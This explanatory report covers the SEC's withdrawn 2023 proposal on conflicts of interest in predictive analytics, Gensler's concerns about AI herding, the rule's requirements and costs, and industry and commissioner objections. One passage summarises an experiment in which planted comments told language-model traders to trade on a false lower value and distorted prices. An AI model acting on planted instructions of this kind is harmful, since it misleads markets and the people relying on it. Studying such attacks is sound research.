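# The SEC's 2023 Proposal on AI Conflicts of Interest and Its AI-Washing Cases

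## Why did Gary Gensler think AI in finance needed new rules?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal regulator of securities markets. In July 2023, under its chair Gary Gensler, it proposed requiring firms that deal with investors to look for and remove conflicts of interest in the software they use, including AI. The industry opposed the proposal, as did two of the five commissioners who vote on the SEC's rules, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Meanwhile, the agency used existing law to penalise firms that made false claims about their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing.

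The proposal covered broker-dealers and investment advisers. A broker-dealer, such as the company behind a brokerage app, trades securities for customers or for itself. An investment adviser charges for advice or for managing money. Investment advisers include fund managers and "robo-advisers", automated services that pick investments for a client.

### The duties that already applied

Brokers and investment advisers already had legal duties to their customers in 2023. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, which the SEC formally interpreted in June 2019. At the same time, the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, which requires a broker-dealer to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. Gensler explained in a speech at Yale Law School, *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024), that neither a broker making a recommendation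 nor an adviser giving advice may put its own interests ahead of the investor's. These duties applied whether a person or an algorithm produced the advice.

Gensler thought existing rules left a gap around digital prompts that might not count as a "recommendation" or "advice". In his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), delivered on the day of the SEC's vote, he pointed to "the flashing button on your screen, the push notification, the colors, the sounds". For example, an app that tells a customer a stock has jumped 12% since the morning has not told him to buy, but he may buy anyway, and the broker may earn money when he does. Gensler argued that investors deserved protection from conflicted prompts even when the prompts were not advice or a recommendation. The gap is clearest for brokers, because Regulation Best Interest applies when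 a broker makes a recommendation. It is less obvious for advisers, whose duty of loyalty to the client does not depend on a particular tip.

### From GameStop to the proposal

The SEC's concern about app prompts predates the excitement over ChatGPT. In January 2021 small investors, many of them trading on their phones, drove up the share price of GameStop, a video-game retailer. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) cite the episode as a case of retail investors following social trends and disregarding what the company was worth.

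In August 2021 the SEC asked the public for comment on "digital engagement practices", the design features and prompts that brokers and advisers use to hold customers' attention. The request also covered predictive data analytics, the SEC's term for techniques, including AI, that find patterns in data to predict or steer what investors do. That October, SEC staff published a report on the GameStop episode and recommended four areas for the commissioners to address. Gensler said in his statement that the 2023 proposal addressed one of them. The proposal began with phone apps, but by the time Gensler defended it, he had connected it to a much larger argument about AI.

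### A conflict that repeats itself

He made that argument nine days before the vote, in a speech the SEC published as *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club* (2023). Gensler split his worries into "micro" and "macro", following Newton, who had thought about both the apple and the cosmos.

Gensler's micro argument starts from AI's ability to predict how each person will respond. A firm can use those predictions to tailor messages, products and prices to each person, a practice Gensler called narrowcasting. If a seller can find the most that each customer is willing to pay, it can charge close to that amount, which shifts value from customers to the firm.

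A firm can create this conflict without committing fraud, simply by including its own interest in the optimization function, the quantity that the software tries to maximize. Suppose an app scores every possible notification on its expected benefit to the customer plus its expected revenue for the broker, and sends the one with the highest total. The two often favor the same notification, but when they don't, the app will sometimes send the one that earns the broker more, and the customer has no way of knowing. Because the same function runs for every customer, the conflict could appear "efficiently at scale", in Gensler's words, rather than one client at a time, as it does with a salesman who has a bad incentive.

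Gensler used himself as an example. His mother used to dress his identical twin Rob in red and him in green, and he thought he might now react less favourably to green prompts. He asked whether a finance platform that worked this out and stopped showing him green would be doing so for the good of his investments or of the firm's revenue. The mechanism is sound, but the evidence is thin. In the speeches and the statement, Gensler named no firm that had done such a thing to its customers and did not estimate what conflicted prompts cost investors.

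### From a shared model to a crisis

The macro argument has more steps, and each depends on the one before.

Gensler expected the economics of AI to leave one platform or a handful dominant. AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours large developers. Other companies then build applications on a large developer's "base model", and the data from those applications improve the model further. At Yale he compared this outcome to markets that were already concentrated, with one leading search engine, one leading retail platform and three leading cloud providers, and he noted that the cloud providers already had ties to the leading AI companies.

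Next, thousands of financial firms come to depend on those few models, or on the same few suppliers of data. They receive the same signal and make similar decisions. Gensler called this herding, and he called the result a monoculture, in which firms relying on the same models or data make the same mistakes together. Finally, because financial firms are tied to one another, a shared mistake can spread into a crisis. He told the Press Club that AI may well "play a central role in the after-action reports of a future financial crisis".

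At Yale, Gensler illustrated his argument with the film *Her*, in which a man finds out that the virtual assistant he loves is talking to 8,316 others. He asked the audience to imagine that she was a base model or a data source that 8,316 financial institutions relied on.

Firms already test their models under guidance on "model risk management". Gensler thought this guidance needed updating and would still fall short, because it deals with risks inside one firm. Each of the 8,316 institutions in the film could check the model against its own business, find it accurate and pass every test without learning how many others relied on the same model. Regulators also tend to look at firms separately. In his *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), addressed to the heads of the other US financial agencies, Gensler observed that they generally regulate particular entities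 or activities, while the danger lay in what those entities had in common. Financial regulators also had no oversight powers over the developers of the base models, as he acknowledged in a webinar that FedScoop reported in *SEC Chair Gensler sounds alarm on risks of large AI-fueled financial models*. He wanted diversity in both models and data sources.

### The 2020 paper

Gensler had worked out most of these concerns before he took office. As a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* with his research assistant Lily Bailey (Gensler and Bailey, 2020). They argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers, could make finance more uniform and more interconnected and open up gaps in regulation. They described five ways this could happen, which Vereckey sets out in *This 2020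 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*.

The first pathway is data. Models that learn from the same datasets will tend to make correlated predictions, and Gensler and Bailey saw data on important subjects becoming concentrated in a few companies, as traffic data had at Google. The second is model design, for which their precedent was the 2008 crisis, when much of the financial sector relied on three rating agencies to judge complex debt. The third is regulation. They expected lightly regulated start-ups to adopt deep learning faster than banks, which would shift activity to where supervision was weakest. They also feared that models at different firms might come to coordinate, and that regulators would notice only afterwards. The last pathway is user interfaces. If many firms offer investment advice through similar chatbots, their clients may all move into or out of an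 asset together.

Opacity makes all of this harder to police. In *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023), Axios quoted the line "If deep learning predictions were explainable, they wouldn't be used in the first place." But a rule requiring explanations gives firms a reason to settle on the same few acceptable models. Gensler and Bailey therefore wanted regulators to offer several ways of complying, according to a summary by Universität Hamburg (2021). They also proposed financial buffers, maps of which firms depend on which outside suppliers, stress tests, and reviews of many firms at once using the same questions.

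"Deep Learning and Financial Stability" described a stage of adoption that had not yet arrived, and it presented its central claim as a hypothesis. Researchers could start to test that claim by 2025.

### Do language models herd?

"Herding" has two meanings here, and the evidence for each is different. Economists usually mean that traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd. Gensler mostly meant that many firms act alike because they rely on the same source, which can happen without any copying.

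Hansen and Lee tested the copying. They took a trading game that two economists, Cipriani and Guarino, had run in 2009 with 32 finance professionals, and gave it to four large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The asset starts at a price of 50. Each trader with inside information gets a private signal, right 70% of the time, about whether the asset is really worth 0 or 100. He also sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or sits out. In one version everybody knows that the asset's value has changed, and copying never pays. In the other a change is only 15% likely, the price reacts slowly to trades, and following the crowd is sometimes the profitable choice. The revised paper, Hansen and Lee (2026), gives these results:

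| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Change certain: followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| Change certain: same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| Change uncertain: followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Change uncertain: same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% |

Even the 9.4% were trades against the crowd. On this evidence, language models herd less than people do, and Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

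Two further experiments by Hansen and Lee are less reassuring. The models had avoided following the crowd partly by mistake, because they usually worked out the asset's value from the signal and ignored the trading history. In one experiment, Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, and they followed it in 47% of decisions in the uncertain version. A bank tuning a model for profit would presumably aim for something similar, though it could not know in advance which trades were right. The other experiment changed the signal colours to red for good news and green for bad. A quarter of all decisions were then errors, all made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. If thousands of firms had relied on that model, they would all have traded in the wrong direction.

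That is Gensler's case, which Hansen and Lee say they did not study. They add that if traders use AI to interpret the news, the signals themselves may become more alike.

Two 2026 studies weaken the argument that investors who use the same model will make the same decision. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. One group used Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action pays. These investors all withdrew together, even when the fund was healthy, because each default they met in training had taught them that staying in was dangerous. Identical language models with identical instructions never withdrew from a healthy fund. When the fund's health was in a middle range, where the sensible choice can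 depend on what others do, they formed different beliefs about one another, and some stayed while others left. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), a set of auction experiments, also documents substantial differences between model families.

The evidence most favourable to Gensler comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed from each model's trades the part that responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained is error, or at least idiosyncrasy, and the question is whether it cancels out across many traders. If each trader's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, then for N traders

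variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of traders, N, grows, but the second does not depend on N, so adding traders cannot remove it. In the experiment the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). The correlation also rose with the models' general ability, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the statistics are weaker than they look. If the finding holds, it is a problem for both Gensler's remedy and his critics, because a market with many competing AI suppliers could still be a monoculture if their models are all good.

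Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one asset. With accurate information, the more of the trading the models did, the closer the price stayed to true value. But when every model read eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high, the price in a market made up entirely of language models strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in a market of random traders. This was a severe test because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, which makes it more like an attack than ordinary bad news.

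In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) made a simulated crash worse without using false news. They added 400 AI traders, all following a model that sells when prices fall, to a crash the size of the one that hit US markets in May 2010, and the fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic loss limits outside the model removed the effect. The simulation assumed that the traders would act alike, so the result bears only on the last step of Gensler's argument, that acting alike can lead to a crash. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) examines the chatbot pathway from the 2020 paper. It models millions of client-facing advice agents that run on the same few AI models. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed back into each agent's risk check.

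This evidence comes from laboratories and simulations, and none of it shows a real market falling because firms shared a model. Authorities have nonetheless moved towards Gensler's view. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, raised the concern about common models in 2024, as Hansen and Lee note. In a policy note on systemic risk, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list model uniformity and market concentration among the five features of AI that concern them. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations and that its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told Parliament testing would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. In June 2026 she indicated that regulators may need more sophisticated frameworks for AI, according to The Next Web (2026). The same month, Democrats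 on the House Financial Services Committee sent Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents, as Wang and Saxena record.

The July 2023 proposal addressed only Gensler's micro argument. It would have required firms to identify conflicts of interest in their dealings with investors and then eliminate or neutralize them. A broker could have removed every conflict from its app and still have taken its signals from the same model as 8,315 other institutions. Gensler described his work on the macro argument, in the webinar that FedScoop covered, as trying to "raise the awareness amongst international colleagues".

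## What would the 2023 proposal have required firms to do?

The proposal consisted of two nearly identical rules, one for broker-dealers and one for investment advisers, with matching changes to the SEC's record-keeping rules. The SEC published it as *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a 65-page notice in the Federal Register of 9 August 2023. The rule text takes up the last few pages, and the rest explains how the SEC expected the rules to work. The agency relied on its authority under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets it prohibit or restrict conflicts of interest that it considers harmful to investors and the public.

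How much work the rules would have meant for a firm depended on four definitions.

### The four definitions

The proposal defined a "covered technology" as an algorithm, a model or any similar analytical, computational or technological method that predicts, forecasts, guides or directs investment-related behavior or its outcomes, or optimizes for them. The definition does not mention AI. One of the SEC's examples was a spreadsheet that uses past correlations between business cycles and the returns on different kinds of assets to improve the mix a firm recommends. The spreadsheet's model would count because the firm uses it to guide what investors do. Off-the-shelf language software that a firm licensed to draft its advertisements would also count. A web page showing a customer's balance and past performance would not count, nor would a chatbot that resets passwords.

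An "investor interaction" meant engaging or communicating with an investor, including by giving information, soliciting business, or trading in an account that the investor had left the firm to manage. The investor did not have to use the technology directly. If a broker used software to generate an investment idea and then raised it in a face-to-face meeting, that counted. Research pages and news alerts about a customer's "watch list" could count too, although brokers had generally not treated them as recommendations. By covering such communications, the SEC meant to close the gap that Gensler saw in Regulation Best Interest. The rules did not cover software used only in the back office, for example to route orders, settle trades or forecast the firm's cash needs.

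The proposed rules defined "investor" differently for brokers and advisers. For a broker, it meant a retail customer, defined as a natural person, or that person's legal representative, seeking services mainly for personal, family or household purposes. For an adviser, it meant any current or prospective client, or any current or prospective investor in a fund the adviser managed. A pension fund therefore counted as an investor when it put money into a hedge fund, but not when it traded through a broker. The SEC reasoned that fund managers raise the same concerns as other advisers because they can use the same technology to target advertisements or design a strategy. The adviser rule applied only to firms registered, or required to register, with the SEC, so it excluded advisers that register with a state instead.

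The proposal defined a "conflict of interest" as any use of a covered technology that took into consideration an interest of the firm or of a person associated with it, even if that interest was one factor among thousands. The SEC argued that a firm could not know which of these factors did harm unless it had examined them all. A "conflict" was therefore a reason to investigate and did not by itself mean that the firm had done anything wrong. The SEC saw that the term might confuse people and asked whether "technology conflict" or "potential conflict of interest" would be a better name.

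### Evaluate and test

The proposal would first have required a firm to evaluate each covered technology that it used, or might foreseeably use, with investors and to identify any conflict of interest. The firm would have had to test the technology before introducing it, before any material modification, and periodically afterwards, but the SEC did not prescribe a method or an interval. Extending a tool to new classes of assets would have been a material modification, while a security patch or a bug fix generally would not.

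For a simple spreadsheet, an employee could check whether the formulas gave any weight to the firm's revenue. For more advanced technology, the SEC suggested having staff who understood both the programming language and the firm's legal duties review the source code and data. A firm that licensed its software might not have access to the code. It could use the supplier's documentation if that was detailed enough, but its own tests would then matter more because they might reveal a function the documentation left out.

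The notice recommends A/B testing for some complex tools. The firm runs the technology with and without a suspect factor and compares the results. If the recommendations change when the firm removes its revenue data, revenue was influencing them. Some models also "drift", meaning their outputs shift after launch because the new data differ from the training data. In this way, constant re-optimization can turn a small bias into a large one. A firm might need to test a model prone to drift more often, even if nobody had changed the code.

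### Decide whether the firm came first

A firm that found a conflict would have had to determine whether it placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests. The SEC set no numerical threshold. The determination would have depended on the facts of each case, though the SEC worked through several examples.

In one example, an adviser builds a financial model of a company to decide whether clients should invest in it. The model estimates both the return clients might get and the performance fee the adviser might earn. Including the fee creates a conflict of interest. The adviser may still conclude that it has not put its own interest first if the outcome for clients is at least as good as it would be without the fee in the model. But if the model excludes investments that offer clients an acceptable return because the fee would be too small, the adviser has put itself first.

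A more debatable example is software that tells customers to "hold steady" during a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. The trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue, so there is a conflict of interest. The SEC still thought the firm could reasonably find that it had not put its own interests ahead of its customers', if the message was mainly meant to stop them from overreacting to short-term market moves. This seems generous, since customers can be at risk of panicking before the firm's fees start to fall.

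### Eliminate or neutralize

Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralize only the conflicts that placed their interests ahead of investors', and they could choose how. For example, a robo-adviser might steer clients into its own funds when cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The firm could eliminate the conflict by deleting the data that identify which funds are its own. It could neutralize the conflict by keeping those data and giving enough extra weight to cost or risk-adjusted returns that its own interest no longer prevailed, which the SEC called a "counterweight". Trained staff could also screen the output before passing it on to investors. Whatever the method, the interaction could no longer place the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, so replacing revenue with another variable that tracks it would not have been enough.

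A firm would have had to fix a conflict "promptly" after it determined, or reasonably should have determined, that the conflict put the firm's interests ahead of investors', so failing to look would not have excused it. The proposal set no fixed deadline because some fixes, such as changing a setting, take less time than others, such as rewriting and retesting code. A firm would have had to fix any such conflict in a new product before launching it.

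### An invented example

Return to the app that scores each message on its benefit to the customer plus its revenue for the broker, and give the revenue a weight, w:

score = investor benefit + w × firm revenue

The weight w sets how much the firm's revenue counts. The app can send either an alert about options trading or a reminder about an index fund. All the numbers are made up.

| Message | Benefit | Revenue | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0 |
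|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options alert | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Index-fund reminder | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5 |

At w = 0.5 the app sends the options alert, by 6 to 5.5, although the reminder would help the customer more. Because the firm's revenue has changed the outcome to the customer's disadvantage, the firm must eliminate or neutralize the conflict. At w = 0.1 the reminder wins by 5.1 to 2.8. The firm must still document a conflict, because the score takes revenue into account, but this comparison does not show the firm putting its interests ahead of the customer's. At w = 0 the score no longer includes revenue.

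The alert scores higher than the reminder when 2 + 8w is greater than 5 + w, or when w is above 3/7 (about 0.43). That threshold applies only to this pair of messages, so a lower w isn't necessarily safe. At w = 0.1, an alert with a benefit of 4.5 and revenue of 8 would score 5.3 and outrank the reminder, even though the reminder is better for the customer. Any positive weight on revenue can change which message ranks first if their benefits are close enough, so a firm that lowered w but kept it above zero would have to test it across the whole range of messages.

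A counterweight has the same weakness. If the firm keeps w at 0.5 but multiplies every benefit by five, the reminder wins by 25.5 to 14. These scores are five times those for w = 0.1, so the two methods rank every possible message the same way. Setting w to zero removes revenue from the score, provided that "benefit" really measures benefit. If an app measured it by how often customers trade, revenue would still affect the score indirectly.

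The firm might instead use revenue only to break ties between equally beneficial messages. The SEC's examples are inconsistent on whether this would put the firm's interests ahead of its clients'. A revenue tie-breaker would pass the test in the performance-fee example, where a conflict was harmless if clients did equally well with or without it. It would fail the test in an example about a broker's list of investment ideas, where the firm put its own interests first if its algorithm tended to give investments that were more profitable for it greater prominence than others "of equal or better quality".

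### Policies and records

Any firm that used a covered technology with investors would have needed written policies, even if it had never found a conflict. The policies would have had to describe how the firm would evaluate its technologies, how it would decide whether a conflict placed its interests ahead of investors' interests, and how it would choose a remedy. The firm would also have had to describe each technology's material features and any associated conflicts before using it. At least once a year, it would have had to review whether the policies were adequate and effective, and document the review in writing. Failing to adopt the policies would have been a violation even if no investor was harmed.

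The record-keeping changes went into more detail. A firm would have kept:

- a list of every covered technology it used with investors, with the date of its introduction and of each material modification, and a comparison of its intended and actual use and results
- the date, method and findings of each test, and any changes or restrictions that followed
- its reasons for each decision about whether a conflict put it first, and an account of each remedy
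- any disclosures about the technology that it gave to investors
- every occasion on which someone altered, overrode or disabled a technology, with the date and the reason, including every request by an investor to alter or restrict one

Brokers would have had to preserve these records for at least six years. The SEC wanted them partly so that its examiners could check whether a firm had complied. In the invented example, an examiner could have asked for the records showing why the firm chose 0.1 and which messages it had tested.

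### Two exceptions

The rules would not have covered contacts made solely to meet a legal obligation, or solely to give clerical or general administrative support, because these did not count as investor interactions. A chatbot that only told customers when a branch opens would have been exempt. If it also advised them on whether to buy a security, it would have lost the exemption, and the firm would have had to consider all of its functions. A firm that sent out a legally required document with a link to a page prompting people to trade would have had to treat the link as an investor interaction.

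Under a narrower exception, a firm would not have had to eliminate or neutralize a conflict that existed solely because it wanted to open a new account for an investor. Without this exception, the rules could have covered almost any advertisement, since winning a customer is always in the firm's interest. The firm would still have had to evaluate the technology. The exception also would not have covered attempts to steer people into options or into margin trading, where the customer invests with borrowed money. The SEC gave the example of a chatbot that approaches only people whose online data identify them as heavy gamblers, because they are likely to buy risky products that earn the firm more.

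### Why disclosure would not do

Under existing law, a firm can address many conflicts of interest by disclosing them to its customers. An adviser's disclosure must be full and fair enough for the client to give informed consent. Under the proposal, disclosure would not have been enough if a firm's use of a covered technology created a conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests.

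The SEC's first reason for doubting that disclosure would be enough was scale, which had also been Gensler's first concern. Software can spread a conflict faster than a firm can send timely warnings. Timing was another problem, because a single notice covering the whole relationship may be too vague to help, but a notice with every prompt would be too frequent for anyone to read. A firm also may not understand a complex model well enough to describe the conflict truthfully. The SEC's last reason was that points, badges and push notifications can encourage customers to trade out of habit or impulse. These customers do not necessarily lack information, so giving them more may not change what they do.

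These arguments are much stronger for a stream of personalized prompts than for the spreadsheet, whose conflict a firm could probably explain in a paragraph. The SEC asked commenters whether some conflicts were better suited to disclosure than others, and whether it was right to think that scale could make informed consent unachievable.

The notice also cites a case involving a named firm, which Gensler's speeches did not. In June 2022 the SEC settled a case involving the brokerage group Charles Schwab over robo-adviser portfolios marketed as having no advisory fee. According to the SEC, the portfolios held preset amounts of cash because an affiliate was guaranteed revenue at those levels, and clients were not told of the conflict. The case shows that automated advice can expose many clients to the same conflict at once. It is weaker support for the new rules, because the cash levels were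 fixed in advance, no model was learning how to influence anyone, and existing law already covered the alleged failure to disclose.

### Models that nobody can explain

The evaluation duty would have been hardest to meet for "black box" models, where it is unclear which inputs the model relies on and how it weighs them. The SEC acknowledged that a large language model may draw on millions of data points, and that a firm may not know what is in a training set taken from the entire internet, but it made no exception for such models. A firm that could not identify all the conflicts associated with a model would probably have been unable to comply, and so would have had to stop using it with investors in that form, even if it had licensed the model from someone else.

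The SEC suggested that a firm could build in "explainability" features that show the reasons for the model's output, or limit which staff could use the model and for what. If the firm still could not tell whether its own interest came first, it could treat the uncertainty as a conflict and neutralize that conflict, for example by adding a counterweight. This last option is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a firm identify every conflict before going further. It is also unclear how a firm would choose the size of a counterweight to an influence it could not measure.

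The first suggestion depended on firms being able to build such features. The SEC was not sure they could, and it asked commenters about this in the notice. In his 2020 paper, Gensler had also doubted that deep learning could be explained.

### What the SEC thought it would cost

The SEC made separate estimates of the cost of finding and fixing conflicts for firms with simple technology, such as spreadsheets and basic algorithms, and firms with complex technology, such as machine learning. It assumed that managers, lawyers and programmers would do the work at an average of $446 an hour. The five-year totals below are the initial cost plus four years of the annual cost.

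| Cost per firm | Simple: initial | Simple: each later year | Complex: initial | Complex: each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and identify | 10 hours | 5 hours | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| Determine which conflicts need action | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 50 hours | 25 hours |
| Eliminate or neutralize | 10 hours | 5 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Total hours | 25 | 12.5 | 350 | 175 |
| Total cost | $11,150 | $5,575 | $156,100 | $78,050 |

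Over five years this comes to $33,450 for a simple firm and $468,300 for a complex one. The SEC's table lists 16,182 simple firms and 1,798 complex ones. Their combined cost would be about $461 million initially and about $231 million a year, or $1.38 billion over five years. A footnote to the table gives 17,719 simple firms instead, apparently because it counts the advisers with complex technology twice.

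Those figures leave out paperwork, which the SEC estimated separately, using the same costs for simple and complex firms. It estimated that each firm would spend $14,610 a year on adopting and implementing policies, $18,955 on written descriptions of its technology, $2,230 on the yearly review and $7,622 on keeping records. That makes $43,417 a year, nearly eight times what a simple firm would spend each year on dealing with the conflicts. Adding five years of paperwork brings the total to about $250,000 for a simple firm and $685,000 for a complex one. This may be too high, because much of the work of writing a policy is done only once. Even so, by the SEC's estimates, a small adviser using a spreadsheet would have paid far more to describe it than to check it for conflicts. The SEC considered exempting small firms but decided against it, reasoning that their customers deserved the same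 protection.

The SEC did not estimate the dollar value of the benefits to investors or of the indirect costs. It expected that firms might pass some of the expense on to customers, and that some firms might give up useful technology that posed no conflict because proving this would be too expensive.

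## Why was the proposal opposed, and how did it end?

The SEC voted 3–2 on 26 July 2023 to propose the rules, with the Democratic majority in favour, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* (2023). The two Republican commissioners published dissents the same day, Hester Peirce in *Through the Looking Glass* (2023) and Mark Uyeda in *Statement on the Proposals* (2023). Together, Peirce and Uyeda raised most of the objections that the industry made before the comment period closed on 10 October.

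### Spreadsheets and calculators

Uyeda called the proposal "breathtakingly broad". He thought "covered technology" might include a simple electronic calculator, or even an abacus, and that firms would spend countless hours documenting why such tools posed no conflict of interest. The SEC had used a spreadsheet as an example of covered technology, but whether a calculator would qualify is debatable, since a device that only does sums does not obviously predict or guide anything.

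The SEC responded that firms with simple tools could evaluate them in simple steps. Those firms would still have had to do the paperwork, which made up most of their estimated costs.

Some supporters of the proposal agreed that the definition needed work. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, backed the proposal but accepted that cautious firms could waste time on technologies "no one is worried about" (NASAA, 2023). It suggested covering only methods that were designed to generate a conflict, or could generate one, because of how they worked. For example, if an employee uses a spreadsheet of fees to decide which fund to push, the conflict comes from the employee rather than the spreadsheet. However, a firm would still have to examine a tool to learn whether it could generate a conflict.

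The critics were right that the proposal was too broad. The law professors Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards (2023) defended broad wording in *Comment letter of scholars of securities regulation, financial advice, and technology law*. They argued that a rule listing particular kinds of AI would soon be outdated, and that a court might use the list to exclude cruder ways of influencing customers. But even they wanted the SEC to set limits on "indirect" uses, which at the extreme could include internet search engines. Mulholland (2024) recalls in *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* that William Birdthistle, who was a key drafter of the proposal and headed the SEC's Division of Investment Management at the time, told a congressional hearing in September 2023 that its breadth concerned him too.

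### Software and people

The SEC described its proposal as technology neutral. Peirce replied that singling out certain technologies for an onerous review, and refusing to accept disclosure as a remedy, amounted to "banning technologies we do not like". She pointed out that the SEC expected some firms to give up automated advice because of the cost.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the first one. A definition that covers both a spreadsheet and a large language model does not favour one over the other, and Peirce partly conceded this in one of the ten questions she put to the staff. The proposed rules did treat software differently from people. A salesman who had a bad incentive but used no software would have remained under the old rules, and Peirce also asked whether humans aren't even more complex than AI.

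The SEC justified the difference by the number of investors that software can reach. Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards added that an employee who passes on a program's suggestion may use his own judgment, a buffer that is missing when the program prompts the investor directly. This is a reason to be stricter with apps that deal directly with customers than with software an adviser consults, but the proposal covered both, as the three professors wanted.

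### Can disclosure protect people who don't read it?

Peirce found the SEC's treatment of disclosure the most troubling part of the proposal. US securities law relies heavily on requiring firms to tell investors the facts and letting investors decide. She thought the SEC had come to see investors as "powerless pawns" of software built to exploit their psychology. The Investment Company Institute (2023), the main trade association for US investment funds, added that a firm could send disclosures as quickly as it sent prompts.

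Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards had a good answer to this. In the stock market, disclosure protects even people who never read it. Professionals read a company's filings and trade on what they learn, the share price adjusts, and everyone else trades at that price. Nothing similar protects the customers of a brokerage app. If only a few of them read a notice about the app's prompts and move to another broker, the firm has little reason to change, and the customers who ignored the notice are no better off, however quickly it was sent.

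NASAA thought disclosure could address plain conflicts but not those that were too subtle or dangerous, and it asked the SEC to explain how to tell them apart. Existing law already made a similar distinction, since Regulation Best Interest bans time-limited sales contests and quotas for specific securities even if the broker discloses them. The Investment Company Institute, which opposed the proposal, cited the SEC's 2019 view that an adviser should eliminate or mitigate a conflict that is too hard to explain to a client. Both sides therefore had reason to accept that disclosure is sometimes not enough. They disagreed about whether it is always inadequate when a conflict involves software, and the SEC had not shown that it is inadequate for simple tools.

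### Did existing duties leave a gap?

Uyeda called the rulemaking "wholly unnecessary". He pointed to the SEC's 2019 standards, which came with Form CRS, a document meant to get firms and customers talking about conflicts and other topics. The Investment Company Institute argued that the SEC had given no example of a new conflict that these standards could not handle. It also argued against the proposal by citing the Charles Schwab case, which the SEC had brought under existing law, and the case of AssetMark, an adviser that agreed in September 2023 to pay more than $18 million over alleged undisclosed conflicts.

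Both cases involved advisers that allegedly hid a conflict, so they have little bearing on a broker whose app encourages customers to trade without recommending anything. NASAA cited a 2021 letter in which the brokerage app Robinhood told the SEC that its customer engagement did not involve making "recommendations". If Robinhood was right, Regulation Best Interest did not apply to its prompts. InsuranceNewsNet reported that Micah Hauptman and Dylan Bruce of the Consumer Federation of America also wrote that firms might use technology to steer investors without formally recommending anything.

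Uyeda left room for a narrower rule, though he did not promise to vote for one. He said that if the proposal was meant to address interactions that were not recommendations, the SEC should have narrowed it to "that perceived gap". The Investment Company Institute also faulted the SEC for not explaining whether a more tailored approach to any gaps in Regulation Best Interest would be better.

Regulators might also have closed the gap by interpreting existing rules. NASAA believed that some prompts already counted as recommendations, and it was consulting on a model state rule to make that explicit. It still preferred a federal rule, because guidance followed by examinations and enforcement would take years and produce inconsistent results. It also wanted the SEC to treat technology as creating a conflict whenever it causes a customer to trade. Otherwise, a broker could defend a feature that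 keeps people on its app by saying that investors should spend more time thinking about their investments.

### Who would pay?

Peirce doubted that firms other than the largest had the staff to do the testing. The SEC had said its rules "could" make it harder for smaller firms to compete, and she asked why it had not written "would". She also found the estimate of 25 hours for a firm with simple technology hard to reconcile with the process the SEC described. NASAA acknowledged the burden on smaller firms and asked for at least a year between adoption and compliance. Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards thought firms could adapt procedures they already had for other rules.

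The Investment Company Institute said the proposal would cost more than $10 billion over ten years by the SEC's own estimates, and that the real cost would be at least $30 billion. The first figure matches the SEC's estimates for roughly 18,000 firms, which come to about $2.5 billion over ten years for dealing with conflicts and $7.8 billion for paperwork. The second depends on costs that the institute believed the SEC had left out or underestimated, and the institute had an interest in a high total.

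Opponents warned that the proposal would hurt small investors too. According to the Investment Company Institute, 69% of households using robo-advisers had less than $250,000 in financial assets. The institute gave the example of software that reminds workers when they save too little to get their employer's full retirement contribution. Even if the software used only each worker's savings and not the firm's revenue, the institute said, the firm would still have to evaluate and document the software, and some firms might stop sending reminders. Six other trade groups argued that the rules would treat ordinary commissions as conflicts and push firms away from brokerage, which they said was how almost all small investors got advice.

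### Did the SEC have the power?

Peirce asked whether the SEC had authority to regulate brokers' interactions with investors when they made no recommendation, or whether this was a "backdoor attempt" to expand Regulation Best Interest. The SEC based the proposal on two parallel provisions added by the Dodd-Frank Act, section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act for advisers and section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act for brokers. Each lets the SEC prohibit or restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes".

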